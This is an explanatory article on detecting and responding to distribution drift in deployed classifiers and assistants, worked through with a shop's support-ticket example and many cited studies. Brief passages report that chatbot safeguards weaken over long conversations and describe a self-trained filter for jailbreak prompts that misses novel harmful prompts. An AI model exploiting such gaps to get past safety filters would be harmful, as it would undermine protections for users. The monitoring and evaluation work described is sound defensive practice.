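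In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several messages. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once. Most of the decline came from inconsistency, in that the same model could do well in one run and badly in the next. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then stuck to it.

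A customer might ask whether they can return a coat, then mention that it was a gift, and then that it was bought on clearance. If the assistant promised a refund after the first message, it may stick to that promise after the third. The experiment is good evidence about conversations like this one, where important facts arrive late, but weaker evidence about the effect of length alone, because a person may also spend 13 rounds polishing a draft that was sound from the start. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the 39% is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

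Safety can decline too. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement from August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. The statement gave no figure for how often this happened. A model's refusal of a dangerous request in the first message is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same request in the fiftieth.

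Since then, the number of messages has become a poorer guide to the length of a task. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out on its own. In Claude Code, the typical session that produced a blog post contained one prompt from a person. A test with one prompt has as many human messages as that session, but it may still be far too short if the real task involves dozens of steps.

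Long conversations also make production traffic harder to turn into a test. Microsoft has extended its descriptors to cover whole conversations and individual messages in context, but these descriptions don't supply the user's replies. Replaying a recorded chat only partly solves this, because if a new version of the shop's assistant asks whether the coat was a gift, the customer's next recorded message may answer a question that only the old version asked. Testers can use a simulated customer who responds to the new reply, as Laban and colleagues did, but they then need to check that the simulated customer behaves like the real ones.

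## Does a drift alarm mean that the model is failing?

A drift alarm means that recent messages differ from the baseline by more than some threshold. A model is failing if it gives too many wrong answers. Either can happen without the other, so the shop's support classifier can be in any of four situations:

| | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Messages change | After the holidays, returns grow from 10% to 40% of messages, and the classifier is weak on returns | A courier strike doubles the share of delivery questions, which the classifier handles nearly as well as billing questions |
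| Messages look the same | The returns team takes over missing parcels, so the same complaints now need a different label | An ordinary week |

A drift score can help an operator tell the top row from the bottom one, but not the left column from the right.

### Why a large shift can be cheap and a small one costly

Let L(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about message x. Its expected error rate is the sum of P(x)L(x) over all messages. When the data change, the error rate changes by

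sum of (P_new(x) − P_old(x)) × L_old(x) + sum of P_new(x) × (L_new(x) − L_old(x))

The first sum is the effect of a new mix of messages, and the second is the effect of new right answers. A drift score measures the gap between P_new and P_old but contains no information about L. The table applies this to the shop, where the classifier is right on 95% of billing, 90% of delivery and 60% of returns messages:

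| Change | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday returns (60/30/10 becomes 30/30/40) | 0.106 | 90% | 79.5% |
| Courier strike (60/30/10 becomes 30/60/10) | 0.074 | 90% | 88.5% |
| Loyalty questions reach 4% of traffic, all in the billing cluster | 0.0002 | 90% | 86.4% |
| Missing parcels, 5% of traffic, change teams | 0 | 90% | 85.5% |

The strike moves 30% of the traffic and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The loyalty questions lower accuracy by more than twice as much, but their drift score is over 300 times smaller. They barely change the size of the billing cluster, but they raise the error rate inside it from 5% to about 11%.

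In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, whatever their statistical type. In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones. To a person, moving the digit within the frame looked like the mildest distortion, but it reduced the network's performance the most.

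### Harm that no test on inputs can detect

In the last row of the table, customers write exactly what they wrote before. Any test that uses only their messages is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm than in an ordinary week, even with a better embedding or a larger sample.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows, on tabular data, that a model can fail without setting off a drift detector. Swapping the correct labels of test examples while leaving the inputs alone made accuracy collapse, but the detector's score stayed the same as with no shift. Changing the share of each class also changed the inputs, and the detector usually picked up the shift if the inputs changed enough.

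The right answer can also depend on facts that a message leaves out. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that established methods account only for shifts in what a model can pick up from the text. Suppose the shop gives customers 30 days to return online purchases and 14 days for purchases in its new store. The right answer to "I bought this three weeks ago, can I still return it?" is then yes for an online purchase and no for one made in the store. As more of these questions come from store customers, an assistant that always says yes will be wrong more often, even if the wording of the questions never changes.

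### Significant but trivial

Many monitors raise an alarm when a difference is statistically significant. With enough messages, almost any difference is significant. Suppose a cluster grows from 10.0% to 10.2% of messages. With n messages in both the baseline and the window, and an average share p of 10.1%, the z-score is

z = 0.002 / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With a million messages on each side, z is about 4.7, and chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a million. With a thousand on each side, z is about 0.15, which could easily be chance. The gap becomes significant at the 5% level at around 174,000 messages on each side.

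The shift is the same size in every case. Even if the classifier got all the extra messages wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. An operator that handles many messages should therefore set a minimum size of change as well as a significance level.

### Thresholds from quiet periods

A standard threshold can be just as misleading when there is little data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, by drawing each day's batch at random from a public dataset on people's incomes. With batches of 50 records, the population stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days at its usual threshold of 0.2. The number of days with false alarms fell to about 12 with batches of 150, 1.6 with batches of 200, and zero with batches of 300.

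Most of this follows from arithmetic. With ten bins and a batch of 50, chance alone gives the index an average value of about 9/50, or 0.18. The dataset has 14 features, so on most days the index will exceed 0.2 for at least one of them. Singh's results for other detectors are less convincing. A test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave 0.4 or fewer. Singh also concludes that correcting for repeated tests greatly reduced false alarms, yet the detailed tables list the same counts with and without the correction.

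An operator can set a threshold from the system's own history instead of borrowing one. The shop could take 60 days on which staff checks found nothing wrong, calculate each day's drift score and use the highest as the threshold. If such days are interchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 61 chance of scoring higher than all 60, so the shop should expect a false alarm about every two months. Unlike a textbook threshold, this one allows for ordinary variation such as busy Mondays, but it misses any variation that didn't occur in those 60 days, such as a change in January. Crossing it shows only that a day is unusual for the shop, not whether the change is harmful.

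### The cost of testing every day

When there is no drift, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If the operator runs the test daily for 30 days without drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, assuming the days are independent. If the operator tests ten clusters separately each day, they should expect 15 false alarms over the same period.

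Dividing the 5% by 30, the number of tests, raises the z-score needed for an alarm from 1.96 to 3.14, so a shift has to be 60% larger to trigger one. Monitoring also has no set end date, so the total number of tests to divide by isn't known. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider giving the i-th test a level of 5% × 6/(π²i²), because these levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the testing continues. But the first test then gets a level of 3% and the thirtieth only 0.003%. When successive tests reuse the same accumulating data, the correction loses a lot of sensitivity because it doesn't account for the overlap between them.

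Sequential tests deal with the problem more efficiently. They work like the bets in Zhou and colleagues' drift monitor, and an operator can apply them directly to mistakes. Suppose staff check randomly chosen messages one at a time, and the shop wants an alarm if the error rate rises above 8%. A notional balance starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 1.46 and each right answer by 0.96. At an error rate of exactly 8%, the average multiplier is

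0.08 × 1.46 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 1

so the balance has no tendency to grow. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore look after every message, for as long as it likes, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If loyalty questions raise the error rate from 8% to 11.7%, the balance typically reaches 20 after about 360 checked messages. If the error rate rises to 20%, it takes about 70. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar relation for its own method, whose expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

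### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test that ignores harmless changes. It has four steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from before deployment, and calculate an upper bound on the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in errors that the operator is willing to accept.
3. As labels for new data arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the new error rate. This bound has to hold at every moment, as in the betting example.
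4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The test works with delayed labels and makes no assumption about the type of shift, but its tolerance has to be chosen carefully. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. With those settings and a normal error rate of 8%, the shop would get an alarm only once the test showed with confidence that the error rate exceeded 15.5%. The loyalty questions raise the rate to 11.7%, so the test would treat them as benign, although the classifier gets every one of them wrong. The test accepts any measure of loss that has an upper limit, so the shop could give more weight to serious mistakes or run separate tests for important groups.

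A long good record can also delay an alarm because, if the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. After 5,000 good checks, a 10-point rise in errors would have to last for another 5,000 checks before the average rose by 5 points. Starting a fresh test at regular intervals avoids this but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ intervals. With a new test every day and δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 days, so the shop would need a much smaller δ.

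### Estimating accuracy without labels

The tests above need right answers for at least some new messages. Several methods try to do without them by using the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed one of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC). For the shop it would work like this:

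1. Run the classifier on 1,000 labelled messages from before deployment. Suppose it gets 80 wrong.
2. Sort the messages by confidence and place a threshold just above the 80 lowest, so that the share below the threshold equals the error rate. Suppose this falls at 62% confidence.
3. Run the classifier on new, unlabelled messages and count how many fall below 62%. If 13% do, the estimated error rate is 13% and the estimated accuracy is 87%.

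ATC can give a good estimate even if the model was right about some of the messages below the threshold. Perhaps it was right about 30 of the 80 and wrong about 30 messages above the threshold, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The estimate for the new messages will be good if they still cancel out there.

Most of the tests used images, but two used text. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling:

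| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two trained models | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| ATC | 1.6 | 7.1 |

ATC was the most accurate on both, though on reviews it was only slightly better than the average confidence. An error of 7 points is too large for many purposes, and it's nearly twice the fall in accuracy that the loyalty questions cause.

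Accuracy is even harder to estimate on new kinds of input. Garg and colleagues tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar kind of animal within a familiar class. The version of ATC that usually did best was off by 7 to 18 points on these, compared with 4 to 10 on familiar subtypes. The shop's case is worse because none of the classifier's labels is right for a loyalty question. If the classifier gives every loyalty question 94% confidence, ATC counts them all as correct. Estimated accuracy then rises from 92% to 92.3%, while true accuracy falls to 88.3%.

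### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can be perfect. An operator with unlimited labelled data from before deployment and unlimited unlabelled messages from after it would know the old distribution of messages and labels, P_old(x,y), and the new distribution of messages, P_new(x), but not how likely each label now is for a given message, P_new(y|x). Unless some assumption determines P_new(y|x), at least two versions of it, A and B, fit everything the operator has.

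For a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, the proof uses a classifier that answers 0 on messages where class 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 where class 1 is less likely under A. This classifier is more likely to be wrong under A on every message where A and B differ, so its total error rate is higher under A. But an estimation method receives the same data whichever version is true, so it must give the same accuracy estimate, which is wrong for at least one version.

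An operator who knows only that a shift is either covariate shift or label shift can't work out how many mistakes the classifier is making. In the earlier example, the classifier assigns customers who write "I want my money back" to billing, and their share of all messages grows from 2.2% to 4.6%. If this is covariate shift, 45% of them still want the returns team, and these mistakes make up 2.1% of all traffic. If it is label shift caused by a surge in returns, 87% of them want the returns team, and the mistakes make up 4.0%. The messages are identical in both cases, so the operator needs outside information, such as a count of parcels coming back to the warehouse.

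The proof means that each estimate depends on an assumption that the new messages cannot confirm. An estimate can still be useful when that assumption is reasonable, for example when a shop hasn't changed its policies or products and only the mix of known requests has changed.

### Substitutes for labels

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of a new shift by reproducing it in labelled baseline data and measuring how the model performs. This requires knowing where the shift came from, because a change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can look alike. The alarm on the design platform's search bar, which coincided with a pipeline change, shows how easily the two get confused. If the shop's messages suddenly became shorter, the shop could simulate a population change by selecting short messages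 from its labelled archive, and a pipeline fault by cutting long ones off. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved the estimates. Because the archive keeps its old labels, the method can't reveal that a right answer has changed.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) feeds these predictions into a sequential test. The second model has to tell the worst cases from the best, but it doesn't have to predict the size of each error. But the paper notes that without labels from production, nobody can be sure the alarm remains reliable as the data shift.

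Later methods make different assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that earlier detectors tend to raise false alarms when a shift is harmless, and proves that its monitor detects deterioration if the data change in certain ways. *WATCH* (2025) uses a betting-based test of how unusual each new example is compared with earlier ones, and reweights the earlier examples to allow for expected changes. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), this lets WATCH adapt to mild covariate shift and still react quickly to harmful shifts. The same paper criticizes these tools for not being linked to a procedure for responding to an alarm.

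A compromise is to combine a few true labels with many machine-made ones, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does. In the basic version of this idea, a language model might judge 10,000 of the shop's tickets and find 5% misrouted. Staff check 200 of the same tickets and find that the judge's figure for those is 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8%. If the judge and the staff disagree on about 3% of tickets, the standard error is roughly 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 from the staff's checks alone. Without the judge, staff would have to check about 490 tickets to get the same precision.

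A correction for the judge's mistakes can be wrong if it depends on the share of right answers in the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that this share often differs from the share in real use. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On a calibration set in which half the answers are right, 76% of approved answers are right and 7% of rejected ones are. If the shop's assistant is right 90% of the time in real use, applying those two percentages gives an estimate of 68%. A safer correction uses the approval rates of 95% and 30%, which don't depend on how many answers are right. The judge approves 88.5% of the assistant's answers, so the estimate is (88.5 − 30)/(95 − 30), or 90%. This correction also fails if a new topic makes the judge less accurate.

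### Do drift scores predict quality in text?

Gupta and colleagues suggest using drift as an early sign of declining performance when user feedback is unavailable. Evidence from text gives this only limited support. Chang and colleagues predicted accuracy on new kinds of text more closely with their three-part measure than with earlier ones. However, Seegmiller and Preum measured less shift between user groups than over time, even though the loss rate was about twice as high between groups.

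Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested whether several methods could rank datasets by a model's accuracy on them. They trained classifiers to spot offensive tweets from one US city and applied them to 14 others, and did the same for the sentiment of reviews in 15 product categories. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation:

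| Method | Tweets | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Error predictor: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Error predictor: Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Error predictor: GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |

We can conclude little about cluster shares or embedding distances from the poor drift figures, because they come from an unusual measure that compared the wording of the predicted label with that of the possible labels and didn't use the tweet or review directly. The failure of most error predictors on reviews is more informative. Accuracy varied little between product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 2.8 for the cities, so small errors in the estimates could reverse the ranking. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps in accuracy, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Such methods are therefore better at detecting large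 failures than slight declines.

*The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports a much closer link. It tested how well a simple classifier could still recognise sentiment after increasing amounts of random noise were added to the embeddings from 26 models. Three measures of drift each had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy. But only the noise changed, and adding more of it both moves the embeddings and destroys information. The result supports using drift scores to detect a damaged embedding step, but doesn't show that they can distinguish harmful new topics from harmless ones.

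### Alert fatigue

When harmful changes are rare, most alarms from even a fairly good monitor are false. Suppose a harmful change starts on 1% of days, and the monitor catches 80% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of other days. In 1,000 days there will be 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of alarms are true. If a higher threshold reduces false alarms to 1.6% of those other days and detection to 60%, still only 27% of alarms are true.

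For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 people who maintain machine-learning systems at different organisations. The most common complaint about data errors was that alarms go off while the model is performing adequately. "You typically ignore most alerts," said one engineer, who estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. At another company, new staff found their first week on call so frightening that a second person always shadowed the shift. None of the participants had found a setting that caught real failures without flooding them with false alarms.

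The engineers worried much less about slow, natural drift, which they said frequent retraining handled. Late labels and corrupted data caused them more trouble. One said that feedback arrived at least two weeks late and sometimes never came.

More recent studies suggest that the problem persists. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and again found complaints about alert fatigue and the difficulty of setting thresholds. About half the respondents had three years' experience or less, so some of the difficulty may reflect inexperience. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources reported alert quality or thresholds as a challenge, and nine reported trouble separating real drift from seasonal variation or noise. The most common challenge, reported in 31 sources,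 was finding the cause of a problem.

### When a drift score is enough

A drift score is good evidence that something has changed, and sometimes that is all an operator needs. If half of all messages suddenly arrive empty or in the wrong encoding, an engineer can start looking for the fault without waiting for labels. If only the mix of known intents has changed, the operator can multiply each intent's new share by its last measured accuracy and add the results to get a reasonable forecast of overall accuracy, as with the fall to 79.5% in the holiday season. Drift scores also help operators choose which messages staff should read first, especially when labels take weeks to arrive.

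An operator needs fresh labels to confirm that accuracy has held up. A steady drift score isn't enough, because the right answers may have changed or an old cluster may contain a small new topic. The operator also needs fresh labels after a policy change, when a new topic appears, and when spammers are trying to make spam resemble ordinary mail. The shop should therefore check a random sample of messages every week, even if there has been no alarm, plus extra messages from any cluster that has grown. It should keep the two samples separate when it calculates overall accuracy, because the extra messages over-represent whatever triggered the alarm.

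## What can be done once the data have moved?

Suppose the shop's classifier starts misrouting 12% of messages instead of the usual 8%, and a drift alarm goes off in the same week. Retraining is the obvious response. But if a faulty import is cutting off the ends of emails, retraining would fit the classifier to damaged text and leave the fault in place. An operator can avoid this by finding the cause first:

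1. Rule out a broken pipeline or a changed model. Engineers compare some original messages with the text that reached the classifier, look through recent software releases and rerun stored messages to see whether the embeddings or answers differ.
2. Find the segment that moved, using cluster shares or a classifier that separates old messages from new ones.
3. Ask staff to label a random sample from that segment.
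4. Estimate how many extra mistakes the segment causes.
5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.

A few labels can be very informative if they come from the right segment of traffic. Suppose the messages least like the baseline make up 5% of traffic, and staff label 50 of them and find that 40 went to the wrong team. If the classifier still misroutes 8% of everything else, its overall error rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 8% = 11.6%. The 50 labels give the segment's contribution with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, while 50 labels drawn from all traffic would give the overall rate with a standard error of 4.5 points. The weekly random sample still has to continue, because the calculation depends on the 8%.

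Reading the 50 messages should also show the cause. If most are about loyalty points, the classifier needs a new intent. If errors have risen but no segment has moved, the correct answer to some question may have changed, and staff should sort the recent mistakes by subject instead.

Sometimes the labels show that no remedy is needed. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, describes a set of 590,000 payment transactions in which 190 of the 428 features shifted significantly between the earlier and later halves. A fraud model's accuracy did not consistently fall, so retraining it because of the shift would probably have helped little.

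### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Classifier or mail filter | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipeline or changed model | Repair the fault or restore the old version | The same, or adapt the prompt to the new model |
| New topic | Add an intent, with examples | Add a document and check that the search finds it |
| Different mix of familiar classes | Reweight the probabilities or move the threshold | Improve the documents for the topics that grew |
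| New wording or content | Retrain on recent examples | Revise the prompt and test it on the new wording |
| New right answer | Correct the old labels, then retrain | Replace the outdated document |
| Unknown | Send the affected messages to a person | Decline to answer and hand over to a person |

Reweighting corrects for label shift without retraining. The operator multiplies each class's probability by its new share of traffic divided by its old share, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. For example, a well-calibrated classifier might give "I want my money back" a 55% probability of being about billing and 45% of being about returns. If billing then falls from 60% to 30% of traffic and returns rise from 10% to 40%, the multipliers are 0.5 and 4. The products are 27.5 and 180, so the probability of returns becomes 180/207.5, or 87%.

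Counting the classifier's labels gives the wrong estimate of each class's new share of messages. Suppose the classifier recognises 60% of returns messages and wrongly labels 3% of other messages as returns. If it now labels 26% of all messages as returns, the true share is (26 − 3)/(60 − 3), or about 40%. Lipton and colleagues estimate the shares of all classes at once, using a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others.

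Changing a mail filter's threshold can make the same correction. If a filter trained on mail that was 90% spam is used on a day when 32% of mail is spam, its odds that a message is spam are about 19 times too high. If blocking a legitimate message does ten times as much harm as missing spam, the filter should block a message only when the true odds of spam exceed 10 to 1 (a probability of 91%). On that day, the threshold for its uncorrected score should rise from 91% to 99.5%.

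Both corrections assume pure label shift, so neither helps with a new topic such as the loyalty scheme.

Until the cause is known, the classifier can abstain, which means passing a message to a person instead of choosing an intent. In the example above, abstaining on the unfamiliar 5% would send staff 50 of every 1,000 messages and prevent 40 mistakes. Sending staff every message would prevent 116 mistakes but require 20 times as much work.

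Each of these remedies needs a new evaluation set. Staff should add messages from the segment that moved and correct any labels that a policy change has made wrong. They should also keep these test messages out of the training data, or the repaired model will look better than it is. Microsoft's test sets, which are refreshed weekly, automate part of this work. The old test set is still useful for checking that a repair hasn't damaged something else.

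### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining takes computing power, and people have to collect labels, test the new model and release it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh this cost against the cost of mistakes:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

Here α = c/(eN), where c is the cost of retraining once, e is the cost of one mistake and N is the number of predictions per period. The total is in units of eN, the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

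Suppose retraining costs the shop $1,000, a misrouted message costs $2 and 5,000 messages arrive each week. Then α is 1,000 / (2 × 5,000) = 0.1, so retraining pays for itself once the weekly reductions in the error rate add up to 10 percentage points. If adding a loyalty intent cuts the error rate by 3.7 points, the shop recovers the cost in just under three weeks. A shop with 500 messages a week would need about 27 weeks and might do better to have staff forward the loyalty questions by hand.

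As a quick check, Regol and colleagues also show that the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. Here L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. With T = 10 weeks, α = 1 and L = 0.01, the limit is 10 − 10 = 0, so the smaller shop should not retrain at all. But a sudden new topic can make L much larger, so an estimate from quiet months may be too low.

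A drift alarm does not reflect these costs. In one experiment on electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average when the cost of retraining was low (α = 0.1) and never when it was high (α = 0.9). ADWIN, a standard detector that looks for a difference between the older and newer parts of a data stream, triggered one retraining on average in both cases, which was too few in the first and too many in the second.

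Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts the error rates of present and future models from a small number of past ones, then compares the likely costs of retraining and waiting. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. The dataset most like spam filtering involved judging whether online reviews were legitimate. On that dataset, the method's cost was less than 1% below that of the best drift detector, so the choice between them hardly matters for such a task.

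### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Dasari compared a fixed retraining schedule with two kinds of trigger, one that fired when recent errors passed a threshold and one that used ADWIN to detect a change in errors. The main experiment used simulated streams of 10,000 examples in which the right answers began to change halfway through. Each policy allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table gives average accuracy after the change began, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings:

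| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule did best except when old patterns kept returning, and in that case its disadvantage could have been due to chance. Retraining when errors crossed a threshold often used up the permitted retrainings on random fluctuations before the data had changed. ADWIN usually missed gradual change because errors rose too slowly to produce a clear contrast between older and recent error rates.

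The case for schedules is weaker than the table suggests. No policy could start a retraining while another was in progress. When retraining took 520 steps, random fluctuations could not set off the error threshold as often, and its accuracy after a sudden change was 71.7%, compared with 49.3% when retraining was quick. The higher figure is slightly better than the schedule's average. A compulsory pause between retrainings might therefore remove much of the threshold's disadvantage. An operator without a strict limit on retrainings would also lose less from an early false alarm, which would cost money but not prevent a later retraining.

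Slow retraining can disrupt a schedule. If a team takes eight days to train, test and release a model, and can't start a new run until the last one is finished, a weekly schedule produces a new model only every two weeks.

Dasari also tested a model that adjusted itself slightly after every labelled example. Its accuracy was about 77% under every retraining policy, including no retraining. This is limited evidence for constant updating at the shop, because the experiment used a simple linear model and supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction, while the shop gets right answers late or never.

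Triggers did better in Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. For one type of neural network, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining, 96.7% with regular retraining and 94.8% when a clustering-based drift detector triggered retraining. The detector reduced the number of models trained by more than 58%. However, the researchers chose the detector's settings after measuring the accuracy and the reduction in training that each combination produced. An operator has to choose them in advance and would probably do less well.

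Although the two studies draw different conclusions, regular retraining was more accurate in both, except in Dasari's test of recurring change. Dasari gave schedules and triggers the same maximum number of retrainings, while the malware study allowed the schedule many more than the trigger. The malware result shows that a well-chosen trigger can save a lot of work with only a small loss of accuracy.

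Monthly retraining would be a sensible starting point for the shop, with extra retraining after a policy change or product launch. Staff will know about those events without a detector. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with drift triggers but did not test the combination. None of these experiments used a text classifier like the shop's, so the shop will have to work out the best interval from its own records.

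### Recent data or all data

An operator who retrains also has to decide how much old data to include. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) compared training on a sliding window of recent data with training on the full history, using models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. With regular retraining, the window reduced energy use by up to 25%. The models' ability to rank failures above non-failures was unchanged on one dataset, about 1% better on another and at most 1.5% worse on the third, which covered only 29 days.

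They also tested three drift detectors as triggers for retraining. The best detector for each dataset cut energy use by about 40% on one dataset and by 10% or less on the other two. But one detector never fired on a dataset where the model needed retraining, and two fired so often on another dataset that they used more energy than scheduled retraining. Running the detectors took less than 4% of the energy, so nearly all the difference came from how often they fired.

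A short window can also discard patterns that will return. If the shop retrains at the end of December on the past three months of messages, the training data will include nothing from last January's surge in returns. Customers may again write about gift receipts and duplicate presents in the new year, but the classifier will not have been trained on such messages. Starting from the old model may not prevent this, because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what the network learned from old ones.

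Dasari's loan data contain a small sign of such a loss. A model that updated itself continuously was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled retraining on a small amount of recent data. Dasari attributes the drop to retraining briefly discarding accumulated knowledge.

Keeping all the old data is also risky when the right answers change. If missing-parcel complaints moved to the returns team a month ago, a year of data contains about eleven complaints labelled "delivery" for every one labelled "returns". A classifier trained on them would probably keep sending the complaints to the wrong team. The shop can avoid both problems by correcting the outdated labels and keeping a sample from every season. It should also test any new model on last January's messages before releasing it.

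A mail filter trained only on last month's mail would likewise be poorly prepared for the recurring terms in Fawcett's archive or the reused disguises in Dalvi's simulated contest.

### Training a filter on its own labels

Labelling is often the most expensive part of retraining. In self-training, a model labels new data and then learns from its own labels. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested this on a filter that separates harmful prompts to a language model from harmless ones. They used 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 harmful ones, dated February to December 2023.

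People supplied labels for the first month only. A fixed filter trained on that month became less effective, and its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The self-trained filter followed a weekly cycle:

1. The current filter labels the week's prompts.
2. Software adds the prompts and their labels to the training data, as if the labels were correct.
3. The filter trains again on all the accumulated data and labels the next week's prompts.

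With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed filter missed about 4% of harmful ones over the whole test and the self-trained filter missed 0.3%. Weekly retraining on correct labels did no better than self-training.

Self-training works when each change is small enough for the current filter to label the new prompts correctly. For example, a filter might recognise harmful prompts up to 2 units away from its training examples, on some scale of difference in wording. If the wording of harmful prompts moves 1 unit a month, the filter labels each month's prompts correctly and trains on those labels, so after nine months it can recognise prompts 9 units from where it started. A fixed filter would have begun to fail after two months. If the wording instead jumps 5 units at once, the filter labels the new prompts harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

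Other results from the study fit this explanation. When people labelled only the first week, and the threshold was set to block 0.3% of harmless prompts, the results were:

| Retraining | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Monthly, on the filter's own labels | 4.4% |
| Weekly, on the filter's own labels | 2.7% |
| Weekly, on correct labels | 0.2% |

With less initial training and longer gaps between updates, self-training was hardly better than doing nothing. The self-trained filter was also tested on two kinds of harmful prompt unlike any in the dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful reply, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

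Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the filter or don't try to evade it. This is rarely true of spammers, so the 0.3% doesn't show how a self-trained mail filter would perform. The test data were also unusually repetitive. The researchers built about 3,000 of the harmful prompts from only 76 source texts, so many later prompts shared most of their wording with earlier ones.

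Self-training also can't detect that a right answer has changed. If the shop started sending complaints about missing parcels to the returns team, a self-trained classifier would still label each new one "delivery" and become more confident in the old answer.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the unlabelled data it receives after deployment. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, applied it to detectors of machine-written text. Human writing changes, so these detectors need recent examples of it, but verified examples are scarce and expensive because text published since 2022 may come from a language model.

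The adaptive detector trains on text known to be machine-written and an unlabelled mixture of recent human and machine writing. Roughly, it looks for a rule that flags all the known machine-written text and as little of the mixture as possible. If human and machine writing are distinguishable, the best rule flags none of the human texts in the mixture, even if people write differently now than they did ten years ago.

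To test this on text with known authorship, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on human-written scientific abstracts from 2010 and machine-written versions of them. They tested the detectors on abstracts from later years up to 2020, before language models were in wide use. An ordinary detector recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. For the adaptive detector, which was given unlabelled text from each test year, the figure fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%. A widely used statistical method estimated that machines had written 15.1% of the sentences in the 2020 abstracts, although the true figure was close to zero.

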